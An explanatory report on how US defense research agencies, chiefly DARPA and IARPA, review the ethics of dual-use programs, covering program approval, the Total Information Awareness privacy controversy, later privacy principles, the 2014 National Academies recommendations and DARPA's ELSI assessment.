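# How defense research agencies have reviewed the ethics of dual-use programs

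## How defense research agencies choose programs and where ethics review enters

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk military research for the US Department of Defense. President Eisenhower founded it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, and its funding helped produce the internet, stealth aircraft and drones. DARPA runs no laboratories. Its staff hire companies, universities and government laboratories, which the agency calls performers. In fiscal year 2020, industry did 62% of the work by value and universities 18%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). DARPA's budget for fiscal year 2026 is $4.322 billion, and the president requested $5.039 billion for 2027.

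The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) follows the same model for the 18 US intelligence agencies. It dates from 2007 and is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. IARPA has no operational mission and deploys no technology. It passes its results to the intelligence agencies, which decide what to do with them.

Much of what the two agencies fund is dual-use, a term with two meanings. The US government and the European Commission use it for technology with both civilian and military applications, as does *Framing the Issues* (2014), part of a report on military technology by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Writers on biosecurity more often mean beneficial work that someone could use to cause harm. A defense agency has to consider both meanings, since police forces may buy its surveillance software and a hostile state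 may steal it.

The usual label for the resulting worries is ELSI, short for ethical, legal and societal implications (or issues). The National Academies treat ethical issues as being about what people regard as right and societal issues as being about what people regard as desirable, with law overlapping both and often trailing them. The label comes from the Human Genome Project, which in the late 1980s set aside money for research on the consequences of its own work, including who should have access to genetic information and how to protect people from its disclosure. The money funded scholarship but did not give the scholars a veto over the sequencing. Federal rules on experiments with human subjects, by contrast, require institutions to set up review boards that can approve, modify or reject a study.

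### From an idea to an approved program

A DARPA program begins with a program manager, who conceives it, finds money for it and steers it. Office directors may want work in some area, but it happens only if a program manager wants to run it. Many program managers already have an idea when they join the agency. In *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*, one former program manager recalls meeting the agency's director and starting work three weeks later on ideas of their own choosing.

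Some research starts before any program exists. Small "seedling" awards often inform new programs, and DARPA (2025) offered to make some of these awards within 30 days of notifying the winner, if the winner accepts preset terms. Part of a program's research may therefore already be under way by the time anyone reviews the program as a whole.

To get a program, the manager must answer the Heilmeier questions, which George Heilmeier drew up while he directed the agency from 1975 to 1977. DARPA's *Structured for innovation* describes them as the start of every program. In the current version, in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, they cover:

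1. the aim, in words free of jargon
2. how people do the job today and where current practice falls short
3. what is new in the approach, and the grounds for expecting success
4. who would care, and what success would change
5. the risks
6. the cost
7. the time needed
8. the midway and final tests of success

Ethics could come under the fourth or fifth item, but the wording does not require it, and when DARPA officials write about risk they nearly always mean the risk that the technology will not work. In a 2023 Statecraft interview, *How to Predict the Future*, Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018, pointed out that the list also omits whether someone else would do the work anyway and how an adversary would respond to it. IARPA added its own questions about theft and misuse, and DARPA now records a conversation about likely effects, called the ELSI assessment, before approval.

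The fullest public description of the approval process, DARPA (2016), is ten years old. It describes program managers revising their presentations for months and defending them first inside their own technical office, then before an agency-wide Tech Council. The director and deputy director make the final decision, which is intended to avoid the timid compromises of a committee vote. They were more likely to reject an idea for being too modest than for being too ambitious. Matheny compared the process to a cross between a dissertation defense and a pitch to a venture capitalist. Program managers have little reason to volunteer doubts, because their performance, according to Matheny, is measured mainly by whether their programs win approval.

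IARPA also weighs the benefits and drawbacks of secrecy before a program starts and decides whether to keep the program secret. One consideration is whether the researchers it needs have security clearances, which most academics lack. This decision largely determines who outside the agency could review the program.

### From solicitation to hand-over

Once the director approves, the program manager writes a public call for proposals, known as a broad agency announcement. DARPA's *Soliciting, Evaluating, and Selecting Proposals under Broad Agency Announcements and Research Announcements* (2024) requires at least nine officials or offices to review the announcement, including the general counsel, the security directorate, public affairs and the contracting staff. It does not require any of them to judge the ethics of the research itself. Classified announcements can skip review by public affairs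 and the small-business office.

Reviewers then score the proposals on three mandatory criteria: scientific and technical merit, relevance to DARPA's mission, and realistic cost. The program manager may add others, so an ethical criterion is possible but optional. The manager recommends winners, and the director of the technical office decides. The director can choose differently or stop the program by withdrawing its funding. The instruction provides for an "ethics briefing", but it covers reviewers' conflicts of interest and the integrity of the procurement. The closest thing to a trigger for ethics review is the program manager's duty to report any recommended proposal that involves human subjects. The boards that examine such research protect the volunteers in an experiment, but not the people on whom someone may later use the result.

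During the program, funding depends on milestones that the program manager set at the start. DARPA readily stops work. In 2015 it ended development of a launch vehicle in its ALASA program, which aimed to put small satellites into orbit from an aircraft. Tests had shown that the propellant was dangerously volatile, and commercial companies were making launches cheaper. Contracts can end early without scandal, and the milestones could in principle include an ethical condition. At IARPA, outside test teams check the funded researchers' results. Matheny told Statecraft that the agencies typically do not also ask those teams to act as an enemy who has stolen the technology.

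DARPA's budget covers research only through advanced technology development, so a military service or a company has to pay for turning a prototype into a product, which can take five or ten years. The Pentagon reviews the weapons it acquires for compliance with the law of armed conflict. According to the National Academies' *Mechanisms for Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Societal Issues* (2014), that legal review comes early in acquisition, does not cover research and development, and need not foresee every misuse. A weapon that began at DARPA therefore gets its compulsory legal review after the research is over.

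The order of these decisions limits what a review can do at each of them:

| Point of entry | What a review could still change | What stands in its way |
|---|---|---|
| Idea and seedling | Whether anyone pursues the idea at all | Few people know of it, and there may be no written plan |
| Approval | Whether the program exists, its goals, its secrecy | Performers have not yet proposed their methods |
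| Solicitation | The tasks, the selection criteria, the duties in the contracts | The director has already backed the program |
| Selection | Which methods and teams get money | Reviewers see plans, and results may differ |
| Milestones | Whether the next phase goes ahead, and in what form | Performers have staff and reputations invested |
| Hand-over | Who receives the technology and under what rules | The knowledge exists, and others can copy it |

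### The program manager's discretion and the agency's memory

Program managers at the National Science Foundation, a civilian research funder, generally inherit existing programs. They must convene peer review panels and choose projects largely by the panels' rankings. According to the Congressional Research Service, peer review is optional at DARPA, and the program manager in effect selects and ends projects, subject to the agreement of the office director and the agency's director. Attention to ethics therefore depends heavily on the program manager's judgment. The National Academies called good judgment the first mechanism for spotting problems but observed that program officials had no systematic guidance on how to exercise it, and some officials may never have considered that they had a judgment to make.

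Program managers also stay only about three to five years, and DARPA prints the end date on its managers' badges. One office director put turnover at 25% a year, which would replace all the managers in about four years. IARPA has similar terms. New managers there take over programs "orphaned" by departing ones and expect someone else to finish their own, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps*.

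DARPA defends its staff turnover as deliberate. DARPA (2016) argues that long-serving staff cite old failures as proof that something is impossible, when new tools may have made it possible. Its example is stealth aircraft, which became feasible partly because of new radar-absorbent materials and computers that could keep an oddly shaped plane steady in flight. This argument is reasonable for engineering but applies poorly to ethics, because better materials do not remove the reasons for an old ethical objection. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service complain only that weak institutional memory leads to duplicated work. But an agency can lose track of a promise to limit a technology's use at least as easily, since the manager who made it will probably have left before the technology reaches a user.

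### Three choices in the design of a review

The National Academies distinguish reviews by how formal they are, how much authority they have, and whether they are separate from the research or part of it.

A formal review follows fixed procedures, often with the force of law. An informal one is more like a talk with a well-informed colleague. It is inexpensive, flexible and cooperative, but may leave no record to check later. Formal review takes money and time. The National Academies cite the Food and Drug Administration, whose review of a new drug costs around $1 million, or about 0.1% of the investment in an approved product. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because drug companies know in advance what data the regulator requires, and no such standard exists for a new kind of sensor or microbe.

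Reviewers with binding authority can stop a program's work or funding, whereas a program manager can ignore an advisory review. Binding review causes delay, which the military has reason to fear. In the first Gulf War, the United States used a new bunker-destroying bomb in combat 17 days after starting to develop it. But the National Academies respond that foundational research is rarely that urgent, and that reviewers can examine many concerns while the technical work continues. Most of the work DARPA funds is far less urgent than that bomb was, so the need for speed is a weaker argument against binding review there than in a wartime weapons office.

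Independence is the hardest of the three choices. Reviewers outside a project control their own time and budget and can pursue questions for years, but they struggle to learn what the engineers are doing. Reviewers inside it see the technical details and can influence a design early. But they tend to get too little money, have less control over their agenda, and are easier to co-opt, in which case the review continues but gradually loses its original purpose. The National Academies base part of this comparison on the experience of some of their committee's members, which is thin evidence. They think an agency can use both kinds of reviewer together. They also think a military review must limit its independence by controlling input from people who will not set aside the question of whether developing weapons can be ethical at all.

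These choices combine in different ways. Review by DARPA's general counsel, required for every announcement, is formal and internal. Review by a human-subjects board is formal and binding, but the board belongs to the institution doing the research and is outside DARPA's chain of command. Advice from a friendly professor over the phone is informal and nonbinding, and how independent it is depends on the professor.

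### Four outcomes and the problem of attribution

A review can end in four ways. The work may stop, or it may move to another agency, a classified budget or a private company. The research teams may redesign it, for example by leaving out a dangerous component or restricting access to data. Or the reviewers' concerns may be recorded while the research continues as planned. Relocation is easy to mistake for stopping because the program disappears from the original sponsor's budget in both cases.

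Even with good records, it is hard to tell whether a review caused any of these outcomes. The ALASA launch vehicle had a bad propellant and commercial competitors, and outsiders cannot say which would have been enough on its own to end the program. Officials may also prefer to give a technical reason when the real one is ethical.

The records are often closed. Under DARPA's rules, proposals and their evaluations are protected information, and a program manager may not tell a losing bidder how many proposals came in, how many won or who reviewed them. A proposal rejected on ethical grounds would therefore leave no public record, and classification hides more. There is also little sign that DARPA keeps careful records internally. Government auditors first complained in 1974 that it documented its technology transfers poorly, and the Congressional Research Service reports that inconsistent data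 still prevented a reliable judgment of how well those transfers went. Since DARPA has no dependable count of how often its inventions reach soldiers, it probably has none of how often objections changed a design.

The public record also has a survivorship bias, because outsiders can study only programs that lasted long enough to publish something or that ended in public controversy. A review that works early rejects an idea before anyone outside has heard of it, and a program manager who expects awkward questions may never propose the idea. During the Vietnam War the agency paid for a "mechanical elephant" to carry loads through the jungle. Eberhardt Rechtin, then the agency's director, called it a "damn fool" project and ended it before Congress could take an interest. The story is known because the agency included it in a history it published in 1975.

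Better evidence would be a dated objection, a later change to a solicitation, contract or milestone, and a statement from the person who made the change that the objection was the reason. Timing alone proves little, since a program that ends amid public criticism may have been failing anyway.

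## Privacy review at DARPA after Total Information Awareness

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a DARPA program to find terrorists by searching very large collections of everyday records for suspicious patterns. Congress cut off most of its funding in September 2003, after months of public argument. The public record on TIA is unusually full because legislators demanded a report, the Pentagon's inspector general audited the program, and two expert committees studied it. DARPA later cited TIA's history when it published a set of privacy principles.

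### How the program would have worked

In January 2002 DARPA opened an Information Awareness Office, directed by John Poindexter. The office gathered the agency's existing counterterrorism software projects, added new ones, and planned to combine their products into a single prototype, TIA. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) puts the cost of combining them at about $54 million for fiscal years 2003 to 2005. The component projects, which included translation, face recognition and software for finding links between people, had their own budgets, which together were much larger.

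TIA's planners had the attacks of September 11, 2001 in mind. The hijackers had taken flying lessons but showed little interest in takeoff or landing. They had bought one-way tickets late and with cash, received deposits from abroad, and left telephone records that connected them. According to the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a National Academies study, none of these acts was necessarily unlawful, but a computer that put them together might have raised suspicion in time. TIA would therefore search transactions in bulk, including visa applications, car rentals and purchases of airline tickets and chemicals, for patterns typical of an attack in preparation. Only after finding such a pattern would it identify the people involved. Investigators would then take over under their ordinary rules.

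Private companies already held most of these records. DARPA told Congress that TIA would leave the data where it was and extract only the answers to specific queries. But people had been protected because the records were scattered, and DARPA conceded that its tools could remove this "practical obscurity". Years of payments, bookings and calls reveal far more about someone than a single credit card payment does. Since US law put few limits on the government's access to business records, such a search could be legal and still alarm the public.

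### Privacy research without a privacy review

DARPA recognized the privacy problem early and commissioned a study of privacy technology in 2002. It then started a program called Genisys Privacy Protection, with a planned budget of $13.8 million through fiscal year 2005. The main idea was "selective revelation". An analyst would query the private data through a barrier, which would return a general answer with the identities removed. The analyst would need further permission to see more. Researchers at PARC, a California laboratory, were building the barrier as a separate "privacy appliance", which someone outside the government would operate. It would block combinations of queries that could expose an ordinary citizen, check each user's authority, and keep a log that nobody could alter.

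The National Research Council's 2008 committee found gaps in this design. The designers had given few details of the statistical methods they would use to hide identities. Answers from separate databases can identify someone once an analyst merges them, even if each answer is safe on its own. The methods also did not protect people named in exact records that an authorized user obtained.

DARPA had also scheduled the privacy protections to come after the search tools. It planned to deploy a first TIA prototype in the last months of 2002 and to apply the system to real data with real users from fiscal year 2003 onward. Software to detect privacy violations automatically was not due until September 2006. DARPA responded that its tests used either intelligence that agencies had already obtained lawfully or data about imaginary people. This sensible restriction reduced the risk from the experiments,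 but it could not determine what would happen when another agency took over the tools.

According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), the under secretary responsible for acquisition and technology approved TIA after a briefing from DARPA and did not require the agency to consult the Pentagon's privacy, policy or legal experts. Only one of the four agreements for building the TIA architecture included any work on privacy. In February 2003, after Congress and the public had begun to object, the Pentagon created an internal oversight board, made up of senior defense and intelligence officials, and an outside Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee.

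The auditors thought DARPA should have written a privacy impact assessment, which sets out what personal information a system will use, what could go wrong and how the agency will prevent it. DARPA's director replied that the law did not require one. He also denied that DARPA was building a system for domestic law enforcement, and said that any police agency that wanted the tools would have to get approval from Congress and do its own assessment.

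DARPA was right about the law, which exempted intelligence systems. But senior Pentagon officials had told the press and the Senate that TIA would go to law enforcement if it worked. DARPA's argument depended on a clear separation between research and use, but analysts at the Army Intelligence and Security Command were already testing the prototype, so development and hand-over were happening at the same time. The auditors objected largely on financial grounds, because the Pentagon risked paying for a system that it would have to rebuild or could not lawfully use.

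The Pentagon's inspector general recommended a privacy assessment before similar research went any further, and a privacy ombudsman to examine each such technology. The Pentagon agreed to both, but said its two new boards already amounted to an assessment. The inspector general accepted this, which seems generous, because a board can meet without answering any of the fixed list of questions that an assessment has to answer, usually in public.

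### What Congress banned and what survived

The Pentagon had announced TIA by June 2002, and the program drew criticism from both left and right. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, recounted that the conservative columnist William Safire called it a "super-snoop's dream". The libertarian Cato Institute invoked the East German secret police. In early 2003 Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden that barred the use of TIA against Americans and required a report within 90 days for work to continue. The report had to explain the program, estimate how well it would work and how it would affect privacy, and list the laws that governed its data. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* (2003) suggested that legislators also look at DARPA's dealings with the police and intelligence agencies that might use the system, and at whether it was technically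 feasible.

DARPA delivered the report on May 20, 2003. It also changed "Total" in the program's name to "Terrorism", because the old name had given people the impression that the government would compile dossiers on citizens. According to the report, there would be no reason to continue if the tools could not pick out terrorists' traces even in simulated data, but it set no comparable condition for privacy. It recommended no new laws and described its analysis of the privacy issues as preliminary. In June, Wyden was still "deeply concerned", according to *Wyden Questions Pentagon's TIA Report* (Mark, 2003).

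Section 8131 of the defense appropriations act for 2004 prohibited any federal spending on TIA, on a successor under another name, or on the components DARPA had developed for it. But it made an exception for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism, which were described in a classified annex and would be funded from the intelligence budget. Agencies could use these tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in lawful foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens.

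| Part of the program | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information Awareness Office | Congress ordered DARPA to close it | Department of Defense Inspector General |
| Four research projects for foreign intelligence, three of them originally in TIA | Congress let them continue | Department of Defense Inspector General, which does not name them |
| Tools in the classified annex | Congress funded them through the intelligence budget and restricted their use | Text of the act |
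| Much of the remaining research | It moved to a group that builds technology mainly for the National Security Agency (NSA) | National Research Council, relying on the press |
| PARC's privacy appliance | Work ended with TIA's funding | National Research Council |

Some of these rows may overlap, since the annex is secret. The evidence for the transfer to the NSA group is a 2006 *National Journal* article, based on documents and intelligence sources, which reported that officials had renamed key projects and kept their funding, often under the same contracts. Privacy SOS, a campaigning website, cites *USA Today* in identifying one of the transferred projects as software from a company in Austin, Texas, for tracking "deceptive terrorist activity". Two press reports are limited evidence, but the transfer is plausible because the act had openly provided for continued work under a secret budget.

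Congress's ban covered TIA's individual components, including the privacy program. Much of the data-mining research moved elsewhere, but the best-known privacy research stopped. Under an exception to the ban, agencies received money for tools aimed at foreigners, so they probably had less reason to develop protections for Americans. The 2008 committee concluded that Congress had driven the Pentagon's data mining out of public view, freed it from earlier restrictions, and weakened the policy debate. The legal scholar K. A. Taipale had predicted in 2003 that the victory for civil liberties would prove pyrrhic.

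That judgment may be a little harsh, because the limits on deployment were a real restriction, at least on paper, and DARPA had not shown that the privacy appliance would work. But outsiders could not check whether agencies respected the limits, whereas they had been able to read and criticize DARPA's plans. Congress used its binding authority over the budget in a way that left the public knowing less about the research than before.

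### The advisory committee's findings

Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld appointed eight prominent private citizens from both parties to the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee. Newton Minow, who had run the Federal Communications Commission under President Kennedy, chaired it, and the members included a former attorney general and one of the country's leading First Amendment lawyers. Rumsfeld asked them whether the government should pursue such technology and what safeguards it would need. He told them to consider "American values related to privacy" as well as existing law, which allowed them to ask what the law ought to be.

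The Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee's report, *Safeguarding Privacy in the Fight Against Terrorism*, is dated March 2004. Congress had ended Total Information Awareness (TIA) six months earlier, so the committee could no longer influence the program that had prompted its creation. The report called TIA "a flawed effort to achieve worthwhile ends" and found that DARPA had "stumbled badly" by seeming insensitive to privacy, presenting the program poorly, and describing it unclearly and inconsistently. These are mostly criticisms of how DARPA explained TIA. The members agreed unanimously that the government should use data mining against terrorism, but they warned that searches of people who had done nothing suspicious could become a modern version of the general searches that the Bill of Rights was meant to prevent.

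The committee also found that TIA was far from unique. John Marsh, a committee member and former secretary of the army, told Congress in August 2004 that government auditors had since counted 122 running or planned federal data-mining efforts that involved personal information, including 36 that drew on data from private companies. His testimony, in the House Judiciary Committee's *Privacy and Civil Liberties in the Hands of the Government Post-September 11* (2005), explains the committee's 12 recommendations, seven for the Defense Department and five for the whole government.

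Under the committee's plan, the head of an agency would have to authorize data mining in writing. The authorization would state the purpose, the need for the data, the effect on people the system identified, and why no less intrusive method would do. The agency head would also have to be satisfied that the system worked and had an acceptable rate of false alarms. The agency would use as little data as possible, remove names where feasible, and keep a tamper-resistant log of who had viewed which data.

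Marsh called the proposals for outside accountability the strongest and most controversial. Under them, an agency would need an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears surveillance applications in secret, before searching identifiable information about Americans. The court could approve a single search or an entire program, and in an emergency it could rule afterward. Each agency's head and privacy officer would brief Congress at least once a year, including on secret programs. The court's review would have been binding and could have covered classified programs. But it applied to the use of data and would not have given anyone a veto over research on invented records.

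In the Department of Defense's *Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee Statement Received* (2004), Rumsfeld thanked the members and called their report "a useful contribution to the national dialogue", but committed himself to nothing. The department added that a number of the issues were outside its purview, although more than half of the recommendations were addressed to it. Marsh regretted that the end of TIA had also ended DARPA's privacy research, and asked for public money to resume it. Four years later, the National Research Council's committee reported that similar programs kept appearing across the government and that nobody connected with them had publicly addressed the privacy concerns raised about TIA's approach. The advisory committee's work therefore belongs under "concerns only recorded", though DARPA later adopted an internal privacy official and a group of outside advisers,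 both much like arrangements the advisory committee had proposed.

### The Policy Analysis Market

In July 2003, two months before the ban on TIA, the Pentagon canceled the Policy Analysis Market, another project of Poindexter's office, after an outcry unrelated to privacy. The project was part of FutureMAP, a DARPA program for which the agency planned to spend $8 million in fiscal years 2004 and 2005. DARPA wanted to know whether prices in a futures market could predict political events. Traders in such a market buy contracts that pay out if a certain event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of how likely the event is.

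Critics objected that the market might reward terrorism, because someone planning an attack could bet on it first. The National Research Council's *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* (2014) treats the case as an example of what happens when an agency neglects ethics. It accepts that the incentive may have been minimal and that the method had some support in the scientific literature. DARPA never explored the method as thoroughly as it might have.

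The objection to FutureMAP was simple, and DARPA had described the program to Congress only two months earlier. But Congress had asked about privacy, so DARPA's report focused on nine programs that could raise serious privacy issues. It put FutureMAP in an appendix of other programs, included "for completeness". The Pentagon's internal oversight board also existed by then, but its assignment centered on TIA's tools and privacy law. The inspector general attributes FutureMAP's end to scrutiny by Congress and the public and mentions no earlier objection from inside the department.

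The work stopped because of public anger rather than any review. An early reviewer who asked how someone might profit from the market could have suggested leaving out contracts on violence or limiting the experiment to harmless events. By July the project was too notorious for anyone to try redesigning it.

### DARPA's privacy principles and panel

DARPA published its privacy principles in the summer of 2010. Route Fifty's *DARPA sets privacy rules for its programs* (2010) reported that the agency presented them as consistent with President Obama's National Security Strategy of that May, and the White House's *DARPA Develops New Privacy Principles* (2010) called them "thoughtful". DARPA promised to consistently examine how its research affects privacy, alongside other ethical, legal and societal implications. It also promised to respond openly to the findings about unclassified work and ensure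 independent review of classified work. To keep these promises, it appointed an internal privacy ombudsman, created an outside panel, and asked the National Academies to study the ethics of new military technology.

That study became the 2014 report that discusses the Policy Analysis Market. It is also the fullest public account of the ombudsman and the panel, but most of its information about them comes from the website of DARPA, which ran the system and had requested the study.

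In 2003, the inspector general recommended an ombudsman who would assess each technology with the general counsel and make sure that safeguards were in place both during development and when another agency took over. DARPA's public description of the role in 2010 was much less detailed. DARPA said the ombudsman would work closely with the Defense Department's Privacy Office, but did not mention any power to delay a program or any duty to report to Congress, which the advisory committee had wanted for privacy officers.

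The outside panel of scholars and experts in privacy policy and technology was generally expected to follow privacy laws, technologies and social norms and analyze their likely effects. In February 2011 it met with DARPA to discuss how privacy law affected the agency's programs and to help design an internal accountability process. The National Research Council's 2014 description of the plan said that panel members would also advise individual program managers early in a program's life. Such early advice addressed a weakness of TIA, whose developers had worked without the Pentagon's privacy experts. But the panel could only advise, and its privacy specialists might also have missed the objection to the Policy Analysis Market, as the officials watching TIA apparently did.

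The National Research Council does not name any program that the panel changed. It says that consultations with program managers were intended but gives no example of one. DARPA copied the panel's format for the advisers to Living Foundries, its synthetic biology program, which is evidence that the agency thought well of the panel but not that the panel affected research. On this evidence, the panel's outcome is at best "concerns only recorded", and any record of those concerns is not public.

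The principles were on DARPA's website on September 1, 2013. DARPA had taken the page down by the time the National Research Council published its report in 2014, so the report cites an archived copy. The removal does not prove that DARPA had abandoned the policy, since agencies reorganize their websites for many reasons, but the principles were voluntary and the page was where DARPA had publicly committed to them.

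The promise of independent review for classified work was the most ambitious of the principles and the least specific. Much of the TIA research had apparently continued in secret, which showed why such a review was needed. But the principles leave out who would conduct it, whether the reviewers would have security clearances, and whether they could stop anything. DARPA promised to "transparently respond" to findings about its unclassified programs, but it did not promise to respond to findings about classified ones, even to a congressional committee or a court that could read the findings in secret.

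## Ethics questions before a DARPA program is approved

A study DARPA requested in 2010 gave the agency a detailed plan for ethics review. An 18-member committee finished the study in December 2013, and the National Research Council published the final version in 2014. DARPA paid for the study but was not required to follow the plan. About ten years later, the agency introduced its own review, the ELSI assessment, which resembles the committee's plan in some ways but is weaker in others.

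### What the National Academies recommended

The committee recommended five processes, beginning with a quick screening of every proposed project, classified or not. Researchers would name the ethical, legal and societal issues they saw in their own work, and someone at the agency would then make an independent judgment. Most projects would raise no new issues and go straight to the normal funding decision. The rest would be reviewed, perhaps by a committee of agency staff who could call in outsiders. The reviewers would ask how likely each problem was, how serious it would be and what could reduce it. They could clear the project, recommend changes, recommend against funding it, or refer the decision to someone more senior.

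Any screening will make mistakes. A false alarm does little harm because the review will correct it, but a missed problem goes through to funding, and only later monitoring can catch it. The committee therefore wanted agencies to re-examine every project periodically, including those that had passed the first screening. The other two processes were public engagement, because the public might notice things that officials had overlooked, and a regular review of the process itself, to check that it had not become a burden on researchers and program managers.

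The committee also wrote a long list of questions for reviewers, grouped mostly by whom a technology might affect, such as soldiers, civilians, and allied governments. Some are uncomfortable for a defense agency. According to the National Research Council's summary, reviewers should ask whether adversaries would copy a technology the United States developed, and whether American restraint might persuade other countries to hold back too.

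The committee thought agency leaders should declare publicly that these issues matter and name an official who is accountable for them. It described one possible model, called "two to hire, one to fire", which companies use when a single mistake could destroy a rocket. An engineer responsible for quality reports to both the project manager, who wants the work done on time, and a head of quality, who wants it done properly. Both must agree to the appointment, and either can remove the engineer from the project. If the team takes shortcuts, the engineer has a duty to tell the head of quality. An ethics reviewer in the same position could go to the accountable official when a program manager refused to listen. The program manager could still remove the reviewer, but the official would have to agree to the replacement.

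The committee wanted the whole process to have a "light footprint". It had seen large organizations turn good policies into mindless checklists, and it thought that screening would rarely, if ever, fill one employee's working week. It also expected screening to take less work as an agency reused its earlier analyses. It offered no data for either estimate. A second reporting line is somewhat at odds with a light footprint, because the second line is useful mainly when people disagree, and disagreements take time.

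Two further recommendations addressed weaknesses that DARPA had. Program managers generally have no training in ethics, so the committee wanted agencies to teach them, perhaps using the fate of Total Information Awareness as a lesson. It also wanted agencies with high staff turnover to record the issues they had faced, how they had responded and what happened next.

### Ten years from report to practice

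There is little public evidence that DARPA acted on the report across the whole agency for most of the next decade, although individual programs took ethical advice. DARPA's *Integrating ELSI* (2024) gives three examples, including the gene-editing program Safe Genes. In 2023, DARPA asked outsiders for ideas on eight topics in its *Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications (ELSI) of Emerging Technologies RFI*, including fair access to new technology, civilian use of military technology, and whether an ethics process designed for one field would work in another.

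The first topic was broad frameworks for evaluating disruptive technologies. DARPA had already paid for such a framework and received it in 2014, but the request did not mention it. Perhaps few people at the agency remembered it after nine years of staff turnover.

That spring DARPA also advertised a one-year pilot post for a scholar of the ethics of technology. The advert, *Visiting Scholar Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications*, said the scholar would advise on programs as they developed, help shape the agency's work on ethics, and do independent research. The post required a security clearance, so the scholar could in principle examine classified programs, but the advert did not say whether the job included them. It said "many" of DARPA's programs raised relevant questions. A year later, the advert for the next scholar, published under the same title, said "all" of them did.

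The first visiting scholar was Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond who studies accountability for accidents in war. According to her essay *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI*, written in a personal capacity, she started around the beginning of 2024, a year that DARPA's director, Stefanie Tompkins, called the "Year of ELSI". Crootof's task was to turn what some program managers already did informally into an explicit, regular practice. Tompkins also hoped that programs would produce information for policymakers. She thought that governments without enough information tended toward extremes, such as banning a technology outright, DefenseScoop reported in *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024).

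### How an ELSI assessment works

The fullest public account is an interview that Crootof gave in July 2024, *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework*, by Frazier, Crootof and Patja (2024). Program managers could consult her at any time, and one might come with a half-formed idea or with a program that was 95% complete. The assessment was the standard part, which was becoming common to all new programs. It worked roughly as follows:

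1. While a program is still taking shape, the program team meets an adviser, who is either the visiting scholar or an outside expert in the subject. The exact moment varies, because DARPA's six technical offices have different procedures.
2. The team explains the problem it wants to solve and the technical approaches it is considering.
3. They discuss what will come up during the program itself. Experiments on animals must comply with regulations, for instance, and a wearable medical device will eventually need approval from the Food and Drug Administration.
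4. They assume that the program meets all its technical milestones and that someone puts the result to use. They then identify who would deploy it, who would operate it and whom it would affect, including whole industries.
5. They look further ahead, at how the technology might change military strategy, what countermeasures it might provoke, and what training and supplies it would require.
6. The adviser and the team draw up recommendations and keep a record of the conversation.

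A recommendation may simply be to talk with DARPA's privacy staff or general counsel. It may also change the program's design by revising the measures of success, or by adding a workshop or a standing group of people the technology would affect.

The questions go well beyond the fifth Heilmeier question, "What are the risks?" Crootof's published list covers sources of error, foreseeable misuse, possible use as a weapon, and who would benefit and who would bear the risks. It also covers the risks of not creating the technology, and whether the benefits and risks are only marginal compared with what existing technology allows. This partly fills the gap about work done elsewhere that Matheny had noticed in the Heilmeier questions.

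The comparison with existing work is fair, but it can be used to justify almost any program, since somebody is usually working on something similar. In the interview, Frazier and colleagues discussed OPTIMA, a $78 million DARPA program to develop more efficient AI chips. Frazier asked whether the agency ever considers not developing such a technology. Crootof replied that the discussions cover both the risks of developing it and the consequences of not doing so. She gave no example of a program that DARPA had dropped because of the risks, though most of her work was on programs still under consideration, which she was not free to discuss.

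The review is advisory. Crootof described no power to stop or delay a program and no requirement that the manager answer a recommendation in writing. She wrote that finding a harmful use might "scuttle" a program, but by her account the people who run the program would make that decision. She did not say whether the director or the Tech Council reads the record before approving a program. This matters because a manager seeking the director's approval can ignore a private warning more easily than one the director has read.

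Her account and DARPA's adverts allow a rough comparison with the 2014 recommendations:

| The National Research Council's recommendation | DARPA's practice by mid-2024 |
|---|---|
| Quick screening of every project | A longer conversation about each new program, still spreading across the technical offices |
| Separate review of projects that raise concerns | No separate stage described, but the adviser could suggest further consultation |
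| Periodic monitoring of all projects | Encouragement to keep asking questions, with no fixed schedule described |
| Engagement with the public | The 2023 request for ideas, outside experts, and workshops where useful |
| Regular review of the process | A new scholar each year, who could keep or discard the predecessor's methods |
| A named, accountable official | Public support from the director and a scholar on a one-year term |

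The National Research Council wanted to screen researchers' proposals, which describe their methods. But DARPA does its assessment before it calls for proposals, so a dangerous method could first appear after the assessment is over.

Crootof reported that program managers usually either already had an answer to her question or admitted that they had not thought of it and started taking notes. Her account is encouraging, but she ran the process. No public record lists the recommendations, the programs that changed or the managers who declined to make changes.

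### The undersea pump

Crootof's main example is Principles of Undersea Magnetohydrodynamic Pumps (PUMP), a program to develop a ship's drive with no moving parts. The drive passes an electric current through seawater inside a magnetic field. The field pushes the charged particles in the water, which drag the rest of the water along and produce thrust. A submarine with this drive could travel almost silently, without a propeller.

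Engineers have pursued magnetohydrodynamic ship propulsion since the 1960s. The best ship so far, the Yamato-1, had an efficiency of about 30% in 1992, and its thrusters made up about 100 of its 185 tons. Its magnetic field was about 4 tesla, about as strong as a hospital scanner's, while newer magnets can reach 20 tesla. In May 2023, DARPA's *Principles of Undersea Magnetohydrodynamic Pumps (PUMP)* called for electrodes that would last five years in seawater and a small prototype with a target efficiency above 70%.

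A program manager who read the Heilmeier question about risk narrowly would worry about weak magnets and corroding electrodes. Crootof suggested a broader reading that would also ask how far the magnetic field would extend outside the vessel, and whether it could disturb whale song or fish migration, or set off mines. The possibility of setting off mines gives the Navy a strong reason to measure the field, regardless of any concern for wildlife.

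But PUMP's manager had already identified the environmental concern and planned research on it before Crootof arrived. The example illustrates the thinking that the assessment was supposed to encourage, but it does not show that the assessment works. If anything, it supports the National Academies' view that the first safeguard is the good judgment of whoever runs the program.

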